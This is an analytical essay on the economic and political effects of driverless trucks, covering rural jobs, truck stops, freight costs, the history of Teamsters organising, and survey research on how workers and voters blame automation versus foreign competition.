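Wang and colleagues used two methods to look for jobs that displaced heavy-truck drivers could move into with little retraining. The first grouped occupations by similarity across 220 measures of skills, education and tasks. The second used a federal job-search tool to find occupations that require similar skills or are in related industries. The resulting jobs included operating logging machines, laying railway track and repairing car bodies.

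There might not be enough alternative jobs if at least 35 percent of heavy-truck drivers lost their work, according to the first method, or at least 50 percent, according to the second. States in the middle of the country were most likely to have too few of these jobs, which paid less than driving.

Long-haul automation alone probably wouldn't reach either limit. Long-haul drivers make up only about one in five heavy-truck drivers, so even if all of them lost their jobs, the loss would be well below 35 percent. But the researchers matched drivers to jobs within whole states. A job in Omaha is little use to a driver who owns a house in western Nebraska and can't sell it for enough to buy one in the city. For many rural drivers, lower pay and distance are likely to be bigger problems than the number of jobs available.

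The Center on Rural Innovation (2022), which promotes technology businesses in small towns, also expects automation in general to harm rural workers disproportionately. It argues that retraining and support for local start-ups can limit the harm. But those measures take years to work, and a 58-year-old driver may reasonably prefer to retire.

### Truck stops and tax revenue

Truck stops employ about 70,000 people. Much of their business comes from drivers taking the breaks and overnight rest that hours-of-service rules require. Drivers who stop overnight need parking, dinner and probably a shower, while driverless trucks need only fuel and may refuel elsewhere.

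In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, 100 drivers stay at a truck stop every night and each spends $30 on food and other goods. Sales to those drivers come to about $1.1 million a year. If half the trucks become driverless, the business loses about $550,000 in sales, and a town with a 2 percent sales tax loses only about $11,000 in revenue. The lost sales matter more than the lost tax because sales help pay cooks, cashiers and cleaners. If the truck stop closed, the town would also lose property tax and possibly its only restaurant.

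A state that driverless trucks cross without stopping would still collect fuel tax from their operators. Under an agreement that covers the 48 mainland states, interstate carriers owe each state fuel tax based on the miles they drive there, wherever they fill up. If the trucks used 5 percent less fuel, as the Transportation Department's researchers assumed, revenue per mile would fall by 5 percent, but an increase in miles driven could easily make up for that.

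Truck stops also serve motorists and local drivers, and a stop with a good mechanic might win contracts to fuel or repair driverless trucks. Stops on busy interstates have the best chance of winning these contracts, but they also depend most on long-haul drivers.

### Where hub jobs would appear

Vaishnav told the University of Michigan that new jobs at transfer hubs could make up for the hours of work lost at truck stops. This is plausible for the country as a whole. Nobody knows yet how many people a busy hub will employ, or whether truck-stop workers would want the jobs or qualify for them.

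The new jobs at truck hubs would be in different places from the jobs lost. Developers want hubs near their customers, usually on the edge of a large city. Many diesel tractors can cover Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix without refuelling. A human driver on that route might stop for the night in a small interstate town such as Van Horn, Texas, or Lordsburg, New Mexico, but a driverless truck wouldn't need to.

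Some rural counties would still benefit, because hubs need a lot of land, which is cheaper 30 or 40 miles outside a city, and people in nearby farming counties could commute to them. But a driver who lives three hours from any hub would have to move to take local runs. One long-haul driver interviewed for the operator-hours study was reluctant to take short-haul work solely because it would mean moving.

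The jobs also need to be worth taking. *Autonomous Trucking Combined with Appropriate Policy* (D'Agostino, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 experts from industry, labour and government in California. D'Agostino concluded that people would keep lasting roles in trucking, in both old and new occupations, but that policy would influence whether the jobs were good and whether displaced workers got retraining.

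Statewide forecasts can hide regional differences. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group (2021), a business association, used the Transportation Department's model to forecast that fast adoption would add about 2,400 jobs in California, roughly 0.01 percent of the state's 18 million or so, even though long-haul driving jobs would fall. If most of the new jobs were in San Jose, they would do little for Stockton or Yuba City, where heavy-truck drivers hold about 3.5 percent of jobs.

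### Cheaper freight for farms and factories

Cheaper freight would help rural producers most when their goods are heavy and don't sell for much. Suppose a grower sends $8,000 worth of onions 1,200 miles at $2.50 a mile. The freight costs $3,000. A 20 percent cut saves $600, or 7.5 percent of the value of the onions. On a trailer of electronics worth $500,000, the same saving is about 0.1 percent. (These prices are also invented.)

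California's agricultural shippers faced record increases in trucking costs in 2021, according to Viscelli and Balcom (2023), in *Ensuring the Supply of Agricultural Truck Drivers*. Driverless trucks might make such increases less common, because growers wouldn't depend on finding drivers at harvest time. But if freight became cheaper for every onion grower, competition would lead them to pass much of the saving on to supermarkets and shoppers. The growers furthest from their customers would gain the most, because they pay the most for freight now.

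Economists at the University of Illinois modeled how much trade between the 48 mainland states would grow if driverless trucks cut transport costs by 35 percent, using their estimates of how strongly trade in each kind of good responds to those costs. The largest percentage gains in exports were in states such as Mississippi, Kentucky, Arkansas, Kansas and Iowa, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Paper: Self-driving trucks will redraw US economic map*. Arkansas and Iowa are also among the states that depend most on truck drivers, so they could have some of the largest gains in exports and some of the largest losses of trucking jobs.

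The extra trade from driverless trucks is worth 40.3 percent of GDP in Mississippi and 5.9 percent in Florida, according to the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The interstate trade effects of autonomous trucks* (2026). Trade figures count the full price of goods, including materials from other states, so the Mississippi figure doesn't mean the state would become 40 percent richer. For example, a factory that buys $70 of wood and foam from elsewhere and sells a $100 chair adds only $30 to the state's GDP.

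The estimate also depends on large assumptions. In *The Impact of Driverless Truck on National and State-level Trade*, an earlier version of the work, Dall'Erba, Ridley and colleagues (2024) chose the 35 percent cut as a scenario to test. In its forecast for Aurora, the Steer Group predicts that the cost of running a truck will fall by only 15 to 25 percent. The response to lower prices also looks high, since a 35 percent cut raises domestic exports by 64 percent in the 2024 version.

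Yang (2022), in *(Don’t) Take Me Home*, found a much weaker response. Using data on truck shipments and prices, he estimated that a 1 percent fall in the price of trucking increases the amount shipped by only 0.57 percent. At that rate, a 35 percent price cut would increase shipments by about 20 percent. Yang counts shipments while the Illinois team counts the value of goods, but that is unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

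Yang also reached a different conclusion about which places would gain. Drivers accept less money for loads that take them home, so states where many drivers live get cheaper freight. He compared where truckers live with where highway inspectors found them working, and estimated that they value a day at home at $93, about half their daily wage. This preference lowers the price of freight leaving California, which has many drivers, by 9 percent and raises it by 9.6 percent in Massachusetts, which has few.

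A driverless truck doesn't have to return to a driver's home. In Yang's simulation, freight prices fall by an average of 28.6 percent, and states with few drivers or long average trips benefit most. Truck traffic grows by the largest percentage in the Northwest and Northeast. The Illinois economists applied the same percentage price cut everywhere, so their results don't include this effect. If Yang is right, a town with many drivers could lose both wages and a small advantage in freight prices that its businesses may not know they have.

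Cheaper freight alone probably wouldn't make up for the wages lost in a county that depends on long-haul driving. FreightWaves reports that Steer forecasts consumer savings of $9 billion a year by 2035, or about $26 for each American. The example county might have 17,000 residents, who would together save about $450,000 a year, while its drivers would lose $5.7 million in wages. In the average rural county, which would lose about 22 driving jobs, drivers would lose $1.3 million. Drivers who found other work would recover much of their lost wages, and the savings would continue every year, so the gap should narrow. A county with a large food plant and few drivers could easily gain more than it lost.

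Remote farms may also get less than the full saving. A person still has to drive the load to a hub, and if the nearest one is 100 miles away, that trip uses up much of the saving. Taejun Mo, the Illinois paper's lead author, told the University of Illinois News Bureau that some of today's transport hubs might lose that role. He also expects trucks to concentrate on the most efficient routes, so that roads with less traffic get less money for repairs.

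### Rural hauling that still needs a driver

Much rural truck driving would be hard to automate. A grain truck may load in a field, and a log truck on a newly built forest road. Someone hauling cattle has to load the animals, check on them during the trip and act quickly if the truck breaks down in hot weather, because they could die during a two-hour wait for a mechanic. These trips also tend to be short or seasonal, which makes it harder to recover the cost of driverless equipment.

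Drivers who lose long-haul work might move into this kind of hauling, since many rural drivers already know the roads and some grew up on farms. But more drivers wouldn't mean more cattle and logs to move, so the newcomers would compete with the people who already do the work.

The Permian Basin is an exception to the idea that rough rural roads protect drivers' jobs. Kodiak's driverless trucks already haul industrial freight there, much of it on private roads with little other traffic, where one customer may control the whole route. Heavy-truck drivers hold about 4 percent of jobs in Midland and Odessa, the region's two main cities, so automating short oilfield trips could affect more local people than automating trucking on the interstates. The trucks also need technicians and dispatchers, and some of those jobs should go to local people, but no published count shows how many there are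 or whether former drivers have taken them.

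## Why truck drivers are hard to organise

By the 1950s the International Brotherhood of Teamsters, the main truckers' union, represented about 90 percent of long-haul drivers, according to Phenomenal World. It now represents almost none of the drivers who haul full truckloads, and these drivers hold most of the jobs exposed to driverless trucks. The Teamsters built their strength on freight terminals and on boycotts of non-union companies. Congress restricted the boycotts in 1947. After it deregulated trucking in 1980, most for-hire freight moved to carriers that don't need terminals.

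### How the Teamsters organised the highways

Until the 1930s the union concentrated on local delivery drivers. Then Farrell Dobbs and other radical organisers in Minneapolis saw that trucks were taking long-distance freight from the railways, and began recruiting long-haul drivers. Wernick's *International Brotherhood of Teamsters*, an encyclopedia history, describes their method. Union members at the city's terminals refused to unload any truck whose driver wasn't a member. A company from another city then had to let its drivers join or lose its Minneapolis business. Once those drivers joined, they did the same at the next terminal. Dave Beck used this "leap-frog" method to organise nearly all the long-haul drivers between Washington state and southern California.

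Dobbs then looked for a place where one contract could set terms for a whole region, and chose Chicago because almost every truck route in the Midwest passed through it. Under the regional contract of 1938, road drivers earned 2.75 cents a mile and 75 cents an hour for lost time, and had to belong to the union.

Refusing to unload another company's truck is a kind of secondary boycott, in which a union presses one business to stop dealing with another. Congress outlawed most secondary boycotts in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, but the Teamsters kept growing for years, partly because they persuaded employers to sign "hot cargo" clauses. In these clauses, employers promised not to make union members handle goods from companies in a dispute with the union. Congress banned the clauses in 1959. By then the union had organised most of the large carriers, so it felt the full effect of the bans only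 later, when it had to organise thousands of new carriers.

Federal regulation also helped. From 1935 the Interstate Commerce Commission limited who could enter the industry and let carriers set their rates together. A carrier could therefore pay higher wages and pass the cost on to customers, because its rivals faced the same union and newcomers couldn't undercut it. By the late 1970s the right to run a single route could sell for more than $1 million, according to FreightWaves' *Why most of America's 2 million long-haul truck drivers aren't unionized*.

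Drivers got a share of those profits. *Trucking Deregulation and Labor Earnings* (1993) estimates that union drivers earned roughly 49 percent more than non-union drivers in the 1970s and at most about 35 percent more in the 1980s. But the gap was far smaller in data that followed the same drivers from one year to the next, so part of it probably arose because union carriers could pick the best drivers.

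In 1964 the Teamsters' president, Jimmy Hoffa, negotiated a single national contract for about 400,000 drivers.

### What deregulation undid

Some truckers wanted to end this system. Independent drivers couldn't get their own operating rights, and union jobs often went to people with family connections. Mike Parkhurst, founder of the truckers' magazine Overdrive, led protests in Washington for deregulation and called drivers "slaves to a monopoly". The Teamsters and the American Trucking Associations lobbied together against deregulation but lost.

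After the Motor Carrier Act of 1980, almost anyone with a truck could haul freight at any price. Most union carriers owned terminals and paid union wages. A truckload carrier needed no terminals, so it could undercut them "with a phone call", according to Land Line's *What a bunch of cheapskates*. In the early 1980s a third of Teamster truck drivers were on long-term layoff, and most of those who lost their jobs went to work for non-union companies.

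The damage continued for decades. Belzer's *Technological Innovation and the Trucking Industry* (2001) found that 70 of the 100 largest carriers of 1980 had closed, merged or been sold. The national contract covered 300,000 to 500,000 workers before deregulation and fewer than 100,000 by 2001. Yellow, one of the last big union carriers, went bankrupt in 2023.

Deregulation also benefited some drivers. The economist Peoples reports that it increased employment in trucking and reduced discrimination in hiring for the well-paid long-distance jobs. Drivers whom the old system had shut out had little reason to want it back, although many of the independent drivers who had campaigned for deregulation ended up earning less.

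### How many drivers belong to a union now

The union share in trucking is much lower than the 13 to 14 percent that writers often give. That figure covers all of transportation and warehousing, including railways, where 61 percent of workers are union members, and airlines, where 41 percent are.

| Group | Year | Union members |
|---|---|---|
| For-hire trucking | 1973 | More than 60% |
| For-hire trucking | 1990 | About 25% |
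| Truck transportation industry | 2023 | 7.3% |
| Couriers and messengers, including parcel companies | 2023 | 16.7% |
| Truck drivers and driver/sales workers | 2018 | 11.3% |

The 2023 figures come from Unionstats' *Union Membership, Coverage, Density and Employment by Industry*, which uses a federal household survey. The trucking figure rests on about 1,500 respondents, so it could easily be off by a percentage point or more. It includes mechanics and office staff but leaves out drivers who work for retailers and manufacturers. The 2018 figure, from Unionstats' *Union Membership, Coverage, Density and Employment*, covers drivers in every industry but includes parcel and delivery van drivers.

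The unionised share of heavy-truck drivers is probably somewhere between 7 and 11 percent. Unionstats counts only people who work for a wage, so including owner-operators would make the share a little lower. For long-haul truckload drivers it is close to zero. Belzer reported in 2001 that the Teamsters had lost every general-freight truckload company they once represented, and Land Line describes these carriers as "all but impossible for the Teamsters to organize".

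### No shared workplace

A union normally needs signatures from 30 percent of the workers to get an election at an American company, and then a majority of the votes to win it. At a less-than-truckload terminal, an organiser can stand at the gate and meet most of the drivers within a week, because they start and finish their runs there. The drivers also know one another, so they can find out who else is willing to sign.

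A truckload carrier with 1,000 drivers may have them spread over 30 states on any given night. Most of the truckers they meet at truck stops and in warehouse queues work for other companies and couldn't vote in the same union election. Drivers can now find each other online, which makes it easier to share complaints, but they have a harder time judging from a Facebook group whether 500 colleagues would vote for a union or strike for one.

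Even where there are terminals, an employer can hold out against a union. The Teamsters won elections at many terminals of Overnite, a less-than-truckload carrier, but couldn't get a first contract. They began a strike in October 1999, which Belzer described nearly two years later as still in effect but ineffectual.

Some drivers also don't want a union. In CCJ's *'Leave us alone'*, a driver named Lauwers said that unions protect people who shouldn't be on the road, and that higher wages would leave carriers with no money to maintain their trucks. The worry about maintenance is reasonable at a company whose competitors are all non-union, but it would matter less if the union could raise wages at every carrier at once, as Hoffa did.

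### Leaving instead of complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it or try to change it. If leaving is easy, fewer people bother to complain, and the ones who care most may be the first to leave.

Truckload drivers can leave a carrier very easily. The National Academies' *Driver Retention and Turnover in Long-Distance Trucking* (2024) gives long-run averages for driver turnover at carriers, based on industry surveys that may not be representative.

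| Type of carrier | Average yearly turnover |
|---|---|
| Large truckload | 92.7% |
| Small truckload | 77.6% |
| Private fleets | 15% |
| Less-than-truckload, between terminals | 11.8% |

If an organiser signed up 100 drivers six months before an election, and all were equally likely to leave, about 63 would still be there to vote at a large truckload carrier, compared with 94 at a less-than-truckload carrier. In practice new recruits leave fastest, so a union could rely on a steadier core of experienced drivers. But it would still have to win over a stream of newcomers, many of whom don't expect to stay.

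High turnover is partly a result of having no union. Less-than-truckload drivers stay because the pay is good and the schedule is regular, and the Teamsters helped to win those conditions. Turnover also can't fully explain why drivers are hard to organise. In the recession of 2009 and 2010, it fell to 39 percent at large truckload carriers and 35 percent at small ones because drivers had few other jobs to go to, but no wave of organising followed.

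Driverless trucks could change the choice that Hirschman described. A driver can escape a bad dispatcher by moving to another carrier, but moving doesn't protect him from a technology that every large carrier can buy. Drivers would then have to leave the occupation, as many would, or try to influence what happens to it. The Academies cite research in which about 18 percent of for-hire drivers changed occupation from one year to the next. That rate is normal for American workers but well above the 10.5 percent that forecasters have used to predict layoffs. Some of the 18 percent may have come back later.

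### Drivers who count as businesses

Owner-operators also face legal barriers. Taft-Hartley excluded independent contractors from the law that protects union organising, so a carrier can refuse to negotiate with them as a group and can drop those who try to organise. Employees who agree not to work for less than $30 an hour are bargaining over wages, but if 50 owner-operators agree not to haul for less than $2.50 a mile, a court may treat them as 50 companies fixing a price in breach of antitrust law.

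The line between employee and contractor is open to dispute. Belzer estimates that 90 percent of drivers who own their trucks work under a carrier's operating authority, and argues that most are employees who also rent the carrier a vehicle. The Teamsters represented such drivers until the union began to lose that role in about the 1970s. A driver can still ask a court or the labour board for employee status, but the outcome depends on the facts of each case. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Boston ruled that jockeys could refuse to race for low pay without breaking antitrust law, even if they were contractors. That ruling may not extend to owner-operators, because they supply a truck worth well over $100,000 as well as their labour, while jockeys supply almost nothing but labour.

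These rules limit bargaining and boycotts, but owner-operators can still lobby together, testify or demonstrate for a law that requires a human driver, because antitrust law generally doesn't apply to political campaigns. The rules therefore help explain why owner-operators have no contracts that restrict driverless trucks, but not why so few of them campaign for legislation.

#### Debt on the truck

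Many drivers who "own" a truck are still paying for it. Under a lease-purchase deal, a carrier leases the truck to a driver, deducts the payments from the driver's earnings and promises ownership at the end. A federal task force recommended in January 2025 that Congress ban these deals.

Suppose a driver who leases a truck from a carrier clears $1,400 a week after fuel and a $900 truck payment (both figures are invented). If the driver protests for a week, they lose the $1,400 and still owe the $900. An employee with the same take-home pay would lose only the $1,400. The leasing driver also depends on the carrier for both loads and truck. If the carrier ends the contract, it can take the truck back, and the driver may lose everything paid towards it.

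Debt can also make drivers angrier. Owner-operators have stopped work when fuel prices rose faster than freight rates and they couldn't cover their payments. But driverless trucks are a less immediate problem than a fuel bill, since they may not affect a particular driver's income for years.

### What one driver gains from campaigning

A driver with no debt, a steady job and plenty of free time might still do nothing to oppose driverless trucks. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a group wins something that benefits every member, those who didn't help benefit too, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others.

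Suppose a law that delayed driverless trucks would be worth $5,000 to each long-haul driver, and that one driver's effort raises the chance of passing it by 1 in 100,000. The driver's expected return is five cents, which wouldn't pay for the phone call. A developer with $2 billion at stake might shift the odds by a full percentage point with a lobbying campaign. (All these numbers are illustrations.)

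| | One driver | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from winning | $5,000 | $2 billion |
| Change in the odds | 0.001% | 1% |
| Expected return | $0.05 | $20 million |

If there are 425,000 long-haul drivers, the delay is worth $2.1 billion to them together, slightly more than the developer would lose. One driver's effort is worth $21,250 to drivers as a group, but that driver gets only five cents of it, while the developer keeps the whole return on its own effort.

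Better information about the threat would make little difference. A driver who came to believe the delay was worth $50,000 would expect to gain 50 cents.

Taken literally, the same arithmetic implies that nobody would vote, and that the Teamsters could never have organised Minneapolis. People also act out of anger, loyalty or a sense of duty. Olson expected small groups to do better than large ones, because each member's contribution matters more and the others notice who isn't helping. A dock worker who refused to unload a non-union truck in 1934 had an immediate effect, and colleagues saw it. Terminals therefore gave the Teamsters a place to meet and also divided a national effort among groups small enough for each person's contribution to matter.

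The union also compelled workers to join by making membership a condition of the job. Taft-Hartley banned contracts under which employers could hire only union members, and allowed states to ban compulsory dues. Texas and Arizona, where most of Aurora's driverless routes run, both ban them. In 2023 union contracts covered about 148,000 workers in the trucking industry, about 18,000 of whom weren't members, according to Unionstats.

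### Who speaks for drivers

Olson also described how a large group can organise without compulsion. An association can sell its members something non-members can't get, such as cheap insurance, and use the income to lobby. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) fits this description well. It offers truck insurance, health cover and business advice, and publishes the magazine Land Line. An owner-operator might join for the insurance alone and still help pay for lobbyists.

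Truckers are therefore more organised than they appear from the union figures. But people who join an association for insurance won't necessarily strike, and the association has to divide its lobbying among all the issues that affect small trucking businesses.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Main interest |
|---|---|---|
| Teamsters | Employees, mostly in parcel, less-than-truckload and private fleets | Keeping union jobs and a human in the cab |
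| OOIDA | Owner-operators and other drivers | Freight rates, costs and regulation of small carriers |
| American Trucking Associations | Trucking companies | Lower costs and a reliable supply of drivers |
| Truckers Movement for Justice | Drivers of all kinds, especially in oil and gas | Pay for waiting time and enforcement of safety rules |

The American Trucking Associations (ATA) often speaks for "trucking" in Washington, but its members are the companies that would buy driverless trucks. It differs from drivers most clearly over the supposed driver shortage. The National Academies called claims of a long-term shortage spurious. Land Line's *Truck driver pay study falls flat* (2024) welcomed that finding, while the ATA disputed it, according to CCJ's *ATA contests new report questioning existence of driver shortage*.

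The two drivers' organisations aren't natural allies either. The Teamsters would like more owner-operators to be employees, whom they could organise. Many OOIDA members chose to own a truck to avoid having a boss, and they remember that the union once defended a system that kept them out. Both have reasons to oppose driverless trucks, but a Teamster stands to lose a job and an owner-operator stands to lose customers to a large carrier. A law requiring a human in every cab would help both, but limits on layoffs would do nothing for the owner-operator.

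Two veteran drivers started the Truckers Movement for Justice in a New Jersey parking lot almost 20 years ago. Southern Vision's *Truckers Movement for Justice is Giving Truckers (and the Environment) a Voice* (2025) describes it as run entirely by volunteers. It has members across the country and works with two Mexican truckers' organisations. In a recent campaign in the Permian Basin, it planned a convoy to shut down sand mines because drivers can wait there for up to 36 hours without pay. Kodiak's driverless trucks already haul freight in the same region, yet the group's demands, as Southern Vision reports them, are about pay, training and hazardous loads. That choice is understandable for volunteers with little money, because unpaid waiting already costs these drivers income and a mine or carrier could quickly agree to pay for it.

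### What union contracts can do about driverless trucks

The best-organised drivers work for parcel companies and less-than-truckload carriers. Viscelli estimates that drivers who run between these companies' terminals hold 83,000 of the 294,000 long-haul jobs most at risk. But the Teamsters represent only some of these drivers, since FedEx Freight and Old Dominion, the two largest less-than-truckload carriers, are non-union.

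The union has bargained over new technology before. As sleeper cabs and rail transport of trailers spread in the 1960s, Hoffa tried to limit job losses and get drivers a share of the savings rather than keep the technology out, according to Wernick.

The Teamsters had a similar result with UPS. In the 2018 negotiations, the union first demanded a ban on drones and driverless vehicles, but it settled for a contract that required UPS to give six months' notice of most technological changes and to negotiate over their effects. The contract also reserved for union members any new work that replaced their own. These terms give the union time to prepare and a claim on jobs inspecting or loading driverless trucks, but no power to block the trucks.

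A stronger clause could also backfire. If one union carrier agreed never to use driverless trucks while its non-union rivals bought them, its costs would be higher and it might lose freight, as union carriers did in the 1980s. The Teamsters therefore have a good reason to prefer a law, which would bind every carrier. A contract also does not protect truckload drivers, who have no union to sign one.

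### Whether 2026 is an opening

Benjamin Fong wrote in Phenomenal World in June that the Teamsters have their best chance in decades to organise trucking again. Carriers are short of drivers, demand is strong and drivers are demoralised. Stricter enforcement and the Supreme Court's ruling on brokers should push out some of the cheapest carriers and leave larger companies, which are easier to organise. Fong expects driverless trucks to take at least five years to matter, which he thinks gives drivers time to gain enough control to claim a share of the savings they bring.

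Fong thinks organising company by company through official elections is too slow. He wants the union to copy Dobbs and Hoffa instead, using the places where it is still strong to put pressure on non-union companies that depend on those places. Drivers at PepsiCo and Sysco, for example, deliver to and collect from many docks that non-union truckers also use.

Drivers have more bargaining power when they are scarce, but they can also change jobs more easily. If they can get a raise that way within a week, they have less reason to spend a year organising for one. The National Academies found that turnover rises when freight demand is strong, because carriers offer signing bonuses to lure each other's drivers and hire more beginners, who soon quit.

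The law is a bigger problem for his plan. Fong calls the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces labour law, "effectively a dead letter", and a weak board might be slow to stop a secondary boycott. But Taft-Hartley also lets businesses sue a union in the ordinary courts for damage from an illegal boycott. A union that blocked deliveries to a large distributor could owe millions of dollars.

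The truckload segment would also have to consolidate a great deal before the old method could work there. By Fong's figures, the top five less-than-truckload carriers take about 40 percent of their segment's revenue, while five of the largest truckload carriers take about 4 percent of theirs. If a union organised all five, competitors with almost all of the market could still undercut them. The opportunity he describes looks real at less-than-truckload carriers and private fleets, but much weaker for the truckload drivers who have the most to lose.

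Driverless trucks could eventually bring back something like the old terminals. If most long-haul freight passed through transfer hubs, the local drivers, inspectors and mechanics there would share a workplace and go home every night. They would be easier to organise than long-haul drivers are now, and a strike at a busy hub could stop dozens of driverless trucks. But their jobs would depend on those trucks, so they would be more likely to strike for better pay than to bring back human long-haul drivers.

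## Whom drivers and voters blame for lost work

People tend to demand less of politicians when workers lose jobs to machines than when they lose them to foreign workers, and some workers threatened by machines turn against foreigners instead. Most of the evidence is from surveys about factories or AI in general, so it applies only partly to truckers, who seem to dislike automation more than the public does. But since 2025 the federal government has acted much faster on truckers' complaints about immigrant drivers than on those about driverless trucks.

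### A loss with no date

When the carrier Yellow went bankrupt in 2023, its drivers knew which company had failed and when their jobs had ended. If a carrier buys driverless trucks and hires fewer people, the people it would otherwise have hired don't know that they missed out on a job. One might apply and hear nothing back, and another might take a warehouse job without applying. Federal law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but they don't have to tell anyone about a vacancy they decide not to fill.

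Working drivers can't see their loss either. If a driver's pay rises by 2 percent in a year when it would otherwise have risen by 4 percent, the payslip still shows a raise. (The percentages are invented.)

Automation also gives reporters less to cover than offshoring does. Wu (2021), in *Misattributed blame?*, points out that people can see a factory close and move abroad, while automation usually happens out of public view. When a large national election survey asked Americans in 2016 to name the most important problem facing the country, three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

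Many people also expect machines to take other people's jobs but not their own. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey that Wu cites, two-thirds of Americans expected machines to do much of the work people do today within 50 years, but four-fifths of that group thought their own jobs would still exist.

Driverless trucks are easier to see than factory robots because they run on the same highways as the drivers they might replace. That could make them a stronger grievance than research on factories would predict. But there are very few of them so far, and most have had an observer in the cab, so a passing driver might not notice anything unusual.

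### How the cause of a layoff changes the response

Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, tested whether people care why a job disappears. In 2018 they showed 5,685 Americans a short news story about a garment factory. In each of six versions, the factory was about to close, with 900 jobs at risk, and a company spokesman gave a different reason. A control group read about the factory's plans for the year, with no job losses. Everyone then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, help the workers with benefits or training, or restrict garment imports.

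| Reason for the closure | Wanted import limits |
|---|---|
| No closure (control group) | 10% |
| Bad management | 12% |
| New technology | 16% |
| Lower demand for the product | 17% |
| Production moving to France | 25% |
| Production moving to Cambodia | 31% |
| Production moving to Cambodia, with labour abuses mentioned | 30% |

A story about a closure caused by new technology raised support for import limits by 6 percentage points, although imports had nothing to do with the closure. A story about a move to Cambodia raised that support by 21 points. Support for helping the workers directly started at 68 percent and rose only slightly after the technology story.

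The response also depended on politics. Among Trump supporters, support for import limits was 17 percent in the control group, 25 percent after the technology story and 56 percent after the Cambodia story. Among Clinton supporters, the figures were 7, 8 and 16 percent.

The experiment is good evidence that people respond more strongly to foreign competition than to machines. But participants couldn't choose to restrict the machines, so it can't show that they would have rejected restrictions. That missing option matters for trucking, where the obvious remedy is a law requiring a human in the cab. The participants were also paid online volunteers, younger and better educated than the country as a whole.

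The technology story was also more dramatic than anything likely to happen in trucking soon. In it, 900 jobs in one town were at risk, and a worker described the "devastating consequences". If people react weakly to that, they will probably react even less when a carrier hires fewer new drivers.

### Blaming foreigners for what machines do

In a 2021 study, Wu looked for the same mistake among real workers. Wu matched people's descriptions of their jobs in the 2016 election survey with a published estimate of how easily computers could take over each occupation. The main comparisons covered about 1,800 workers and accounted for party, education, income, attitudes to other ethnic groups and several other factors.

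Workers at greater risk of automation wanted tighter limits on immigration and were more opposed to free-trade agreements. Compared with someone in a job at no risk, a worker in a fully automatable job had about 1.6 times the odds of giving a more restrictive answer on immigration and about 1.4 times the odds of a more hostile answer on trade. Automation risk had no clear link with views on moving jobs abroad, which most people already opposed.

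Wu interprets this as misplaced blame, but the survey had no question about what had caused workers' problems. People in automatable jobs may also differ from others in ways the study couldn't measure. The political scientist Diana Mutz (2021) has also argued that Americans blame trade for job losses caused more by automation.

An experiment in *Restrict foreigners, not robots* (Wu 2023) gives better evidence of cause. Wu reminded some participants that technology displaces workers. Republicans became more likely to want tighter immigration limits, and Democrats became more likely to want higher tariffs. Participants remained reluctant to restrict the technology itself.

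In three studies, Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, tested whether telling people about the jobs that automation threatened would correct the mistake. They kept their views on trade and immigration and didn't become more supportive of retraining, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Zhang describes the same result in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019).

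Zhang found no change in people who were warned about automation, while Wu found that they shifted against foreigners. Neither found that the warning turned people's anger towards machines.

Wu suggests that politicians prefer to talk about trade and immigration partly because the remedies are easy to explain. Voters can see how a tariff would reduce imports or a wall would keep people out, but few want to hold back computers. This explanation fits trucking less well, because a rule requiring a driver in every heavy truck is as easy to understand as a tariff, and voters could support it without giving up home computers or cash machines.

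Two other studies found that workers who feel threatened do want protection. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, most workers thought new technology at work was good, but those who worried about it favoured slowing it down. Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) summarises an experiment in which fear of automation made workers want higher taxes and more redistribution. They also planned to join a union rather than retrain or change occupation.

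This second result comes closest to the resistance one might expect from truckers. But saying in a survey that you would join a union is easier than helping to build one, which a truckload driver would have to do at a company whose workforce is scattered and constantly changing.

### Results since AI became a political issue

Most of these studies predate the recent arguments about AI, so their results could be out of date. Anil Menon and Zhang tested whether people would respond more strongly to a nearer threat. In a study of 2,440 American adults, they told different groups that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060 (UC Merced, 2025). The earlier dates barely changed which policies people wanted. Drivers might likewise react about the same whether they hear that driverless trucks will arrive in 2028 or 2035.

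The largest recent experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and found plenty of concern but little extra willingness to act. Among those who read no political message, 66 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64 percent wanted politicians to act on AI and automation, and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition.

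Other participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an imaginary politician. The pessimistic statement, which included a promise to protect workers, raised support for government action by 6.7 percentage points. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 percentage points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that campaigning on AI changes which policies people want but makes them less likely to act, which would give politicians a reason to avoid the subject.

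About 43 percent of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent went to the website and signed one. Most of those who signed chose the petition that called for both promoting the technology and protecting workers. Three percent of a country is still a lot of people, but the gap is a reason for caution about any survey in which workers say they would protest or join a union.

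Battiston and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Anelli and others that contrasts with Zhang's results. Workers watched a video of an AI system doing the main task of their own occupation, which affected their support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. The results may differ because a video of one's own job is harder to dismiss than a general warning. If so, truckers may react more to seeing empty cabs on their own routes than to forecasts.

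Americans and Canadians still seem to prefer machines to foreign workers. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues asked 6,000 of them to compare scenarios with different effects on jobs and prices. Overall, people preferred generative AI to moving jobs abroad, and lower prices may have mattered as much as jobs. Developers of driverless trucks can promise cheaper freight, although each household would save little.

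That preference may not last. Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians. A significant share expected AI to harm consumers and replace workers, and these people preferred policies that delay job losses to ones that help workers adapt. Their views already followed party lines, which could make AI easier to campaign on but make it harder to build a broad coalition against it.

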